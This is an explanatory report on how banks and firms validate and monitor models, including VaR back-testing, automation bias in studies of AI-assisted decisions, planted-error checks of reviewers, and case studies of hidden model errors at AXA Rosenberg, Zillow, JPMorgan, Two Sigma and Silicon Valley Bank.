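Banks that trade in financial markets see outcomes much sooner. They use value at risk, or VaR, to estimate the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $10 million should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. An estimate that is too low can hide dangerous positions, as JPMorgan's did in 2012.

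The bank back-tests the model by counting exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded the VaR. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced its version of this test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Under the current rules in its *Internal models approach*, the count over 250 days puts the bank in a green, amber or red zone. The zone helps determine a multiplier for the capital the bank must hold against trading losses. The probabilities below come from the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

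| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance if exceptions occur on 1% of days (correct model) | Chance if they occur on 2% of days | Chance if they occur on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | less than 0.1% | 3% | 22% |

Over 250 days, a correct model produces 2.5 exceptions on average, and a model whose VaR is exceeded twice as often as it should be produces five. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. The correct model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time, and the wrong one stays in the green zone 44% of the time.

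Moving the boundary reduces one type of error but increases the other. If supervisors objected to every model with three or more exceptions, they would miss only 12% of models whose loss estimates are exceeded on 2% of days, but they would also object to 46% of correct models. The Basel Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark. In the amber zone, supervisors raise the capital requirement and should encourage the bank to provide more information about its model. In the red zone, they must raise the requirement further or may forbid the bank to use the model for this purpose. Banks also have to document and explain every exception, which can reveal faults that the number of exceptions doesn't show. For example, five exceptions involving the same type of bond suggest a gap in the model, even though five with unrelated causes may be bad luck.

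A longer record would help. Over 1,000 days, or about four years, a correct model would average ten exceptions and the wrong one 20. A test that flagged models with 15 or more exceptions would flag about 8% of correct models and miss about 10% of the wrong ones. But markets and portfolios change a lot in four years, and a model that started to fail last month would still have a mostly good record. These figures also assume that each day is independent, although large losses tend to cluster.

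A bank gets many loan outcomes but has to wait for them, while its VaR model produces a result every day that has to be judged by rare events. In either case, a short record with few errors is weak evidence that the model works. The same is true when a company checks a few hundred pieces of AI-written text for a mistake that occurs in 1% of them.

### Limits, triggers and fallback plans

A bank must also decide how often to run its tests and what to do when a result is bad. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority discussed this with 21 firms on 20 and 22 October 2025, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The slides for the meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), present findings from the regulator's review of how firms govern AI and machine learning.

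Firms often said that the frequency of monitoring depended on a model's risk tier, but most had not put numerical limits in their policies. A policy of "regular monitoring" leaves people to argue about whether a result is bad enough to act on. The example bank could instead require a new validation whenever defaults exceed predictions by 20% for two months in a row. The tiers were also sometimes wrong. Some firms' policies rated every AI model as at least medium in complexity, but their inventories listed such models as low. If monitoring depends on the tier, a model rated too low may be checked too rarely.

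The regulator was also concerned that a check every six months might be too slow for models that recalibrate themselves. Suppose such a model updates weekly and each update raises its predicted default probabilities by 1%, so that a prediction of 3% becomes 3.03%. Nobody would worry about one such change, but after 26 weeks the predictions are about 30% higher, and 3% has become 3.9%. A bank that compares each version only with the previous one will miss this, so it should also compare the current version with the one it approved. The Bank of England recommended keeping track of small changes for this reason.

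It also suggested that banks set measurable triggers for re-validation, approve fallback models in advance and have a way to switch a model off in extreme cases. The example bank could keep its previous credit model ready for use. Without a fallback, an off switch would be of limited use to a bank with 10,000 applications a month, because its loan officers could not assess them all by hand. OSFI's guideline similarly calls for thresholds for poor performance and contingency plans for a model that deteriorates or fails. A breach of the thresholds should lead to an independent review.

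A model's performance can decline because conditions change, not only because of poor testing during development, the cause given in the British regulator's slides. Better testing can find a model that fits its development data too closely, but the veterans' risk score was stable for years before the pandemic changed how often people went to hospital.

### Finding the cause of a decline

When a model's performance falls, many analysts look for the inputs responsible with explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributes to a prediction. The Prudential Regulation Authority warned that these tools are likely to give misleading results when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in a bank's data. For example, larger loans tend to have larger monthly repayments.

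This warning is based on an experiment in *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a post by two Bank of England researchers that gives their own views. They created artificial data with 50 inputs, so that they knew how much each one mattered. They trained four types of model, used four explanation methods to rank the inputs by importance, and repeated the process 500 times. When the inputs were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly with the truth, with a correlation near 1. When the inputs were mildly correlated (about 0.2 for a typical pair), the agreement usually fell to between 0.3 and 0.8. In many runs, one of the three most important inputs dropped out of the top ten, and inputs that hardly mattered took its place.

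An analyst with such a ranking could spend weeks investigating the wrong input while the real fault continued. Cickovic and Serafino suggested explaining groups of related inputs together, or changing the inputs in a structured way and observing how the output responds. Correlation matters in the second method too, because an analyst who doubles the loan amount but leaves the monthly repayment and term unchanged tests the model on a loan the bank would never make.

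## Why do people rely too much on a model, and what counters it?

People check a model less when it is nearly always right, so they miss many of its mistakes. Warnings and training have not prevented this in experiments. A bank can probably do more by limiting where it uses the model and selecting doubtful decisions for closer review.

### The early experiments

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students who did a simulated flying task with a computer aid to students who did it without one. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Each of the 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half of them, the aid announced events and said which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that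 the gauges and map never were.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed only 3% of them. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the instruments contradicted the aid.

Even so, the students did better overall with the aid, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 without it. The aid prevented about eleven ordinary mistakes per person and caused about six new ones. The students relied on it heavily even though they thought it was less reliable than it was. On average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

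Professional pilots behaved similarly. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a false message announced an engine fire. The pilots had five other indicators of fire, which the experimenters had reminded them of beforehand. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards they said such a message alone was not enough evidence of a fire.

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They found automation bias in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. People were most likely to neglect checking a machine when other tasks competed for their attention.

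### Why people stop checking

A short run of good advice may be enough to make people trust a system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good credit model's would be, so the radiologists had more reason to be suspicious than a loan officer has.

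Checking less is partly a sensible response to a good model. Suppose an officer at the example bank handles forty files a day, the model is wrong on 3% of them, and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking every file would take nearly seven hours a day and usually find no more than one or two mistakes. The officer also gets almost no feedback, because defaults come late and the bank never learns which refusals were wrong.

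Disagreeing with the model takes more effort than agreeing. A loan officer can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write a justification to overrule it. If the officer approves a loan against the model's advice and the borrower defaults, people will blame the officer, whereas they will probably blame the model if it recommended the loan. Skitka told Aviation Today that people tend to take mental shortcuts and work less hard when they share a task, even with a computer. They may also treat the computer as an authority.

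The temptation to rely on a model grows when its answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. When the model generates text, a reviewer has to fix a bad draft as well as notice it. Timothy Burdick, a physician who studied AI replies to patients, told Today's Hospitalist for *Writing patient messages with AI* that changing three quarters of a draft may take longer than writing the message from scratch. A tired reviewer therefore has a reason to send a mediocre draft unchanged.

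### Wrong advice from language models

Researchers have recently run similar experiments with large language models, mostly on doctors. In the 2025 trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

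The researchers gave half of the physicians recommendations that contained errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group whose recommendations had no planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since the score covers all six cases, the loss on the three altered ones was probably closer to 28 points.

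The trial had no group without AI, so it couldn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, included such a group and found that people who saw wrong AI suggestions made significantly more wrong decisions than those who saw no suggestions.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations help. 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12 percentage points over the group without AI. The diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5 points and the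 list by 2.5, but these gains could have been due to chance.

When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the first choice on a ranked list in 80% of cases, a diagnosis with reasoning in 30%, and a bare diagnosis in 31%. The reasoning therefore did not make them noticeably better at rejecting wrong advice than no explanation did. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, with 80% of its diagnoses correct against 75% of the bare ones. The reasoning kept its advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but the experiment is stronger evidence against ranked lists than for explanations.

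Citations can mislead people too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

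In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. The apparent support may not have caused the difference, because a persuasive answer could also make its sources look more relevant. Still, a bank should not assume that links to the applicant's documents will enable loan officers to catch a wrong AI summary.

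Wrong advice from a model sometimes does little damage. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw an incorrect prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations, but only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting one.

### Do unused skills fade?

A loan officer who has followed a model for years may become worse at judging applications without it. The best-known evidence of this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it only on randomly chosen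 days.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower in the later period.

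However, the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without experience of AI, and other things changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. She also thought that differences between the patients probably remained after adjustment.

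In the second period, doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues took this as a sign that the doctors' own performance had declined, but a change in patients or more hurried examinations would also have lowered detection rates both with and without the tool.

Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. One explanation Budzyń and colleagues suggested is that the doctors became less attentive when the tool was off. In either case, if a bank switched off a failing model and asked loan officers to decide for themselves, the officers might do worse than their past record suggests.

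### When human review adds accuracy

People also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were deceptive. Those who saw the judgments of a model with 90% accuracy were right 76% of the time, and could have done much better by always following it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than every group of radiologists. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three trials in which physicians using GPT-4 or other AI did not reliably do better than the AI alone.

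Whether review helps depends on two numbers:

change in correct decisions = wrong recommendations corrected − right recommendations spoiled

Suppose the example bank's model is wrong on 300 of 10,000 applications. Officers correct 20% of the wrong recommendations, which is 60, but overrule 1% of the 9,700 right ones, which is 97. The number of wrong decisions rises from 300 to 337. The officers would reduce errors only if they overruled fewer than about 0.6% of the right recommendations. If the model were wrong on 2,000 applications, the same officers would correct 400 recommendations and wrongly overrule only 80. The more accurate the model, the more careful its reviewers must be about overruling it. But this calculation treats all mistakes as equal, and a bank may accept some extra small ones to prevent a few very costly ones.

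Loan officers can add most when they have information that the model lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a lender whose officers decide on small-business loans after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, such as their impression of how well the owner runs the business. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's, as they might if a bonus depended on the number of loans.

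Other evidence from lending favours some discretion. In a randomised field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta, lenders' discretion slightly improved on the machine's recommendations, according to *Rise of the Machines*, a study of automated car lending. The World Economic Forum's *Should credit checks be automated?* (2014) describes an older comparison with an algorithm, in which loan officers cost about $11 per loan and added just over $35 in profit.

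Review can also work well when the answer is in a document that the reviewer can check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether debt cases met legal requirements. An AI assistant that cited the documents raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by 24% to 34%. Answering dermatology questions may take more interpretation than spotting a missing signature, which could be why citations misled some of the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues.

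Human review may add little in the cases that are hardest for a model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Participants who saw its two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Even those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer only 29% of the time. A bank that sends borderline applications to loan officers should therefore give them information that the model lacked, or time to obtain it.

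Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of discrimination by AI, considers a lender who refuses a loan that a model recommended with low confidence. If lenders refuse such loans more often to members of one ethnic group, that group may be worse off than if the model had decided alone.

### How well would bank controls work?

Banks limit the use of models, record overrides, run benchmark models, train users and subject models to effective challenge, which is critical review by people who can get a model changed. The experiments tested few of these controls directly, but their results help show which are likely to reduce overreliance.

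**Limits on use** work even when no one is paying attention. If the bank's software blocks the personal-loan model for loans above $25,000, an officer can't use it for a $40,000 loan, however much they trust it. For loans up to $25,000, the officer is still as likely as before to follow a wrong recommendation.

**Recorded overrides** help the bank find patterns, but if officers must give a reason only when they disagree with the model, agreeing is easier. The bank could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the officer agreed. The reasons officers give may be unreliable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots in simulated flights were likely to "remember" warning signs that had not appeared. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but a bank can't create that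 feeling just by requiring written reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should not harm an officer's career, which would mean not penalising officers for the time a justified override takes.

**Benchmark models** can point reviewers to the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the first model makes 300 wrong recommendations on the bank's 10,000 applications, and a second model disagrees with it on 500 applications, including 150 of the wrong ones. An officer who examines those 500 will find mistakes in 30% of them, compared with 3% of all applications, and so has a much better reason to stay alert. The other 150 mistakes remain hidden because both models agree on them. The bank should hold the disputed applications until someone has examined them. Just showing both scores may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's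 study had accurate gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions.

**Training** looks weak as a remedy on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of it, although there was no untrained group to show how much worse they might have done without it. Alberdi et al. (2009) argued that training and new procedures do not address every cause of apparent overreliance. For example, training does not give a loan officer more time per file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests including cases where the system is known to be wrong, so that users practise rejecting its advice.

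**Effective challenge** is more likely to find a repeated error because validators can examine thousands of decisions together. An officer who sees one nurse wrongly refused may not think it matters, but a validator may notice that the model refuses nurses twice as often as teachers with the same finances. The experiments tested people who judged single cases, so they give little evidence of how well validators do this. Validators may also come to trust a model too much if it has a good record.

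In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher who studies loan decisions recommended clear rules for when and how people may override a model. A bank should also count separately the bad loans that overrides prevent and the good customers they turn away, because a loan officer who looks accurate overall may be doing well on one and badly on the other.

### What a low override rate means

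Suppose two loan officers each review 1,000 recommendations from a model and overrule nine, all of them wrong. One officer has a good model and catches nearly all its mistakes, while the other has a worse model and misses most of its mistakes.

| | Good model, attentive officer | Worse model, inattentive officer |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong recommendations** | 10 | 50 |
| **Share the officer catches** | 90% | 18% |
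| **Overrides** | 9 | 9 |
| **Mistakes that remain** | 1 | 41 |
| **Expected catches among 50 planted errors** | 45 | 9 |

The override rate is 0.9% in both cases. It depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the officer notices, so the bank cannot work out either from the rate alone. A falling rate could mean that the model has improved or that the officer has stopped reading the files.

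The bank can find out by planting errors. It takes cases whose correct answer it knows, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them with the officer's normal work. If the officer catches 9 of 50, the catch rate is about 18%. Dividing the nine overrides in the officer's normal work by 0.18 gives an estimate of 50 real mistakes. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%, which would put the number of real mistakes between about 30 and 100. The bank can narrow the range for a whole team by combining its officers' results.

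A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, used a similar method on doctors. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, between 35% and 45% of them sent each flawed draft unedited, and only one physician corrected all four. One draft described a child's dangerous complication of diabetes as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 noticed. Yet 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

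More than a fifth of those drafts were flawed, so reviewers who see errors less often might do even worse. But the patients were fictitious, and the physicians may take more care with real ones. A bank could reduce both problems by occasionally planting errors in ordinary work. If an officer reviews forty files a day, planting an error in one of them each day would provide 50 tests in ten working weeks.

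The planted errors must resemble the model's real mistakes. Most officers would notice an applicant with an income of $9 million, but noticing it would not show whether they could spot an out-of-date credit score. The bank should also include difficult files with correct recommendations, because an officer who overrules everything would catch every planted error. It must also remove the test cases before they reach a customer or the data it uses to monitor the model.

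## How did hidden model errors build up inside single firms?

In most of the best-documented cases, a firm had an undetected mistake and a warning that somebody saw but did not act on. The mistakes included a missing unit conversion, a wrong formula and price forecasts that were too high. The warnings included client complaints, breached risk limits and a known security gap.

### AXA Rosenberg: a missing conversion

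AXA Rosenberg, an investment manager in California, used a computer model to choose shares for institutional clients, largely without human involvement. One part of the model valued companies. Another estimated risks, including risks that many companies share, such as those of the oil industry. A third part, the optimiser, weighed value against risk and recommended a portfolio. *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong, though the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

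In April 2007 the firm launched a new risk model, which two programmers had connected to the optimiser. Some parts of the risk model produced decimals and others produced percentages, and the programmers' code did not convert the decimals to percentages. A risk of 20%, for example, would arrive as 0.20 and be read as 0.20%, a hundredth of its true size. The optimiser therefore gave shared risks almost no weight, and could fill a portfolio with companies from one industry with little penalty.

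Nobody independent checked the code. The firm's simulations before the launch did not reveal the error, but a sensitivity test might have. If testers had doubled the estimated risk of oil companies and the recommended portfolio had barely changed, they would have known something was wrong.

Before the firm found the error, clients complained of poor returns and of too much money in certain industries. By early 2009 a team in London was testing the model because of these complaints, but poor returns were easy to blame on the financial crisis. In June 2009 an employee working on the next version of the risk model compared it with the existing one, got unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion. By then the error had been affecting portfolios for 26 months.

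The employee wanted to fix the error at once. A senior official refused, told the staff who knew about it to keep quiet, and ruled out telling the chief investment officer. The firm's rules required staff to tell top managers about any control failure with a potential loss of $100,000. In July the firm told a client that market volatility had caused the model's poor performance. At an October board meeting, a director asked about that performance, and the official replied that he was not aware of significant mistakes. The SEC later brought a separate case against Barr Rosenberg, who had created the model, for concealing the error.

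The firm corrected American portfolios in September 2009 and the rest by early November. Its investment committee approved the correction, although some members did not know there had been a mistake. The chief executive learned of the error in late November, and clients learned of it on 15 April 2010, after SEC examiners had announced an inspection. The detection time was 26 months for the employee, 31 for the chief executive and 36 for the clients.

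Consultants the firm hired estimated the losses at $216.8 million across 608 of its 1,421 client portfolios. The firm agreed to repay that amount and pay a $25 million penalty. The estimate covers the entire period of the error and does not separate out losses from the months when it was concealed, but the SEC found that some clients kept losing money in those months.

### Zillow: buying homes faster than results came in

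Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. It used price forecasts to decide what to pay, and could not know whether a forecast was right until it sold the home. If a forecast was 5% too high, Zillow paid too much and found out months later. This made its errors harder to detect than the mistake at AXA Rosenberg, which a careful reader of the code could have found on the first day.

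Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. Zillow bought more than three homes for each one whose resale price it learned. It had bought only 3,805 in the previous quarter.

Growth of this kind makes a delay in finding an error much more expensive. Suppose a company starts overpaying for homes and needs four months to discover it. If it buys 1,000 homes a month, it overpays for 4,000. If it starts at 1,000 and increases its purchases by half every month, it overpays for 8,125. The first resales would give evidence only about the 1,000 homes bought in the first month, roughly an eighth of those affected.

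Revenue growth did not reveal the model errors at Zillow Offers, because selling more homes raises revenue even if the company loses money on each one. Its revenue rose 531% in a year to $1.17 billion, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

In October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, citing a renovation backlog and limited capacity (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021). About two weeks later, on 2 November, it closed its home-buying business. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said in the company's announcement that home prices had proved far less predictable than expected (Zillow, 2021). Zillow lost about $304 million in the quarter because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It also planned to cut 25% of its more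 than 6,400 staff and sell some 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion.

It is unclear when managers first knew that the forecasts were too high, or whether the October explanation was the whole truth. For homes bought in the third quarter, Zillow took at most about four months to detect the error. AXA Rosenberg took 26 months to detect its error, but Zillow was committing several hundred thousand dollars with each decision.

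The model may also have had no mistake that a validator could have fixed. American house prices had risen very fast, and any forecast made in that market could have been badly wrong a few months later. Barton's explanation was that earnings would swing too much if the business kept growing. A limit on unsold homes would have reduced the loss even without better forecasts. For example, Zillow could have waited to increase purchases until it had resold a certain share of the homes bought at current prices.

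### JPMorgan: a new model that halved the reported risk

JPMorgan Chase repeatedly breached its own risk limits in 2012. Its chief investment office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, held a portfolio of credit derivatives. The value of these contracts depends on the risk that companies will default. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, who built the portfolio, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion. A task force at the bank and a US Senate subcommittee both published reports on the losses in 2013.

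The office measured its risk by VaR, the loss a portfolio should rarely exceed in a day. In January 2012 the office's VaR went over its limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Senior managers raised the limit temporarily while the office pressed for approval of a new VaR model it had developed. The bank approved the model at the end of the month. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the office's VaR then fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach.

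A review group independent of the office had examined the model first. The project-management consultancy Calleam summarises what the bank's task force found about that review. The reviewers concentrated on the method and on test results supplied by the office. They did not compare the new model's figures with the old one's, because they reasoned that a more sophisticated model would naturally be more accurate. They also noticed that staff calculated VaR by hand in spreadsheets, which they called "error prone". They asked the office to automate the process, but approved the model anyway and did not check whether the office had done so.

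Comparing the new model with the old one would have shown the reviewers that reported risk was about to halve for the same portfolio. A difference that large requires an explanation before approval, even though it does not prove that the new model was wrong. Staff in the office believed that the old model overstated the risk, and they might have been right.

One of the spreadsheets also contained a wrong formula, which lowered VaR, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported. The spreadsheet was supposed to measure how much certain rates moved, relative to their average level:

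intended: (new rate − old rate) ÷ average of the two rates

actual: (new rate − old rate) ÷ sum of the two rates

If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, the intended formula gives 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40%, but the actual formula gives 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so dividing by the sum instead of the average halved every movement the spreadsheet measured and made markets look calmer than they were. The task force could not work out how much this lowered the total VaR. The error cannot be assumed to explain the halved VaR, because the new model also used a different method and the formula may not have affected every instrument in the portfolio.

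Nobody seems to have noticed the formula until after the bank abandoned the model in May 2012, more than three months after approving it. Many people had seen other warnings, however. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April. In February, another measure of risk indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it turned out to be almost exactly right, though probably partly by luck.

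The traders, meanwhile, understated their losses by valuing their positions too favourably. Managers stopped the trading in late March, after the office had roughly tripled the size of the portfolio in three months. The positions would have lost money however the bank measured them, but the bad model removed one obstacle to making the positions larger. The bank was still looking for a suitable measure a year later, when it adopted at least its fourth VaR model for the portfolio since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

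### Two Sigma: models that changed after approval

Even a thorough review covers only the version of a model that the reviewers see. Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, builds models that forecast the prices of shares and other assets. By March 2019, some of its staff had realised that people could change the settings of models already in use without approval. The firm did not fix this until August 2023. In January 2025, the SEC fined two of the firm's companies $45 million each (InvestmentNews, *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M*). The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings.

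Meanwhile, an employee allegedly took advantage of the gap. In a civil case outlined in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), the SEC alleges that Jian Wu, who developed models at Two Sigma, secretly altered at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. Two Sigma paid for models that produced their own forecasts, but the changes allegedly made Wu's models largely copy the forecasts of other models.

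Copying matters because a firm that combines many forecasts relies on them being different. Suppose it gives ten models equal weight, so that each contributes 10% of the final forecast. If one is secretly a copy of another, the copied forecast gets 20%, and the firm bets twice as much on it as it intended. Each forecast may still look reasonable on its own. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded securities in amounts and concentrations it had not planned, and that this cost some clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

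Wu also faces criminal charges, which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in September 2025 in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*. Prosecutors allege that Wu also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release, and received about $23 million for one year's work as a result. Wu was a fugitive at the time, and no court had tested the allegations.

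Employees began to uncover the alleged scheme in 2023, when they noticed that Wu's models and others were more closely correlated than they should have been, Stempel reported for Reuters. Wu then allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones. The earlier changes had gone unnoticed for more than a year, though the weakness that allowed them had been known for more than two years before the first one. A nightly automatic comparison of each model's live settings with the approved ones could have revealed the first change by the next morning.

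Two Sigma told InvestmentNews that it had reported the problem itself in 2023 and promptly compensated clients. That is much better than what AXA Rosenberg did. But Two Sigma's staff had found the weakness early and at little expense, and the firm lost that benefit by waiting to act.

### Silicon Valley Bank: changing the assumption instead of the risk

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had a model that gave an early warning. The bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It used the model to estimate how far its economic value of equity (EVE) would fall if rates rose. EVE is the present value of everything a bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes.

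The result depends heavily on how long customers will leave their money in the bank. Deposits that stay for years at low interest become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, because replacing them would cost more. Analysts measure sensitivity to interest rates with duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a value falls when rates rise by one percentage point. Suppose a bank has $100 million of bonds with a duration of five years, $90 million of deposits and $10 million of equity, and rates rise by two percentage points.

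| | Deposits have a duration of 2 years | Deposits have a duration of 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Fall in the value of the bonds** | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| **Fall in the value of what the bank owes** | $3.6 million | $7.2 million |
| **Fall in equity** | $6.4 million (64%) | $2.8 million (28%) |

If the bank's limit is a fall of 30%, the bank breaches it under the first assumption and meets it under the second, even though its bonds, customers and real risk are the same.

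SVB had breached its limits for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's April 2023 *Executive Summary* of its review of the bank's failure. In April 2022, the bank dealt with the latest breach by assuming a longer duration for its deposits. The Federal Reserve called this assumption "counterintuitive". Rising rates give customers more reason to move their money elsewhere, and technology companies were also starting to spend their savings. During the same period, the bank removed hedges that would have protected it against higher rates.

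*Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, found that SVB did not back-test its interest-rate models and had no adequate independent team to question their assumptions. The only measure in the SVB board's statement of acceptable risk was one of short-term income, which left out EVE. Managers expected rising rates to increase that income, but in October 2022 they told supervisors that it would fall.

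The bank also failed its internal liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether it could pay out withdrawals in a crisis. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October, managers changed two assumptions, one of which lowered the bank's estimated needs by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why they made the changes. Revising a model after an unwelcome result is legitimate if the revision is correct, but both of these made the bank look safer while customers were withdrawing money.

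Supervisors knew of some of this. An internal report for the last quarter of 2021, cited in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, noted that SVB was over its EVE limits. But supervisors did not issue a formal finding about its interest-rate models until November 2022, seven months after the assumption changed. Bloomberg Law reported that SVB left EVE out of the annual report it published two weeks before it collapsed, so investors also lost one source of information.

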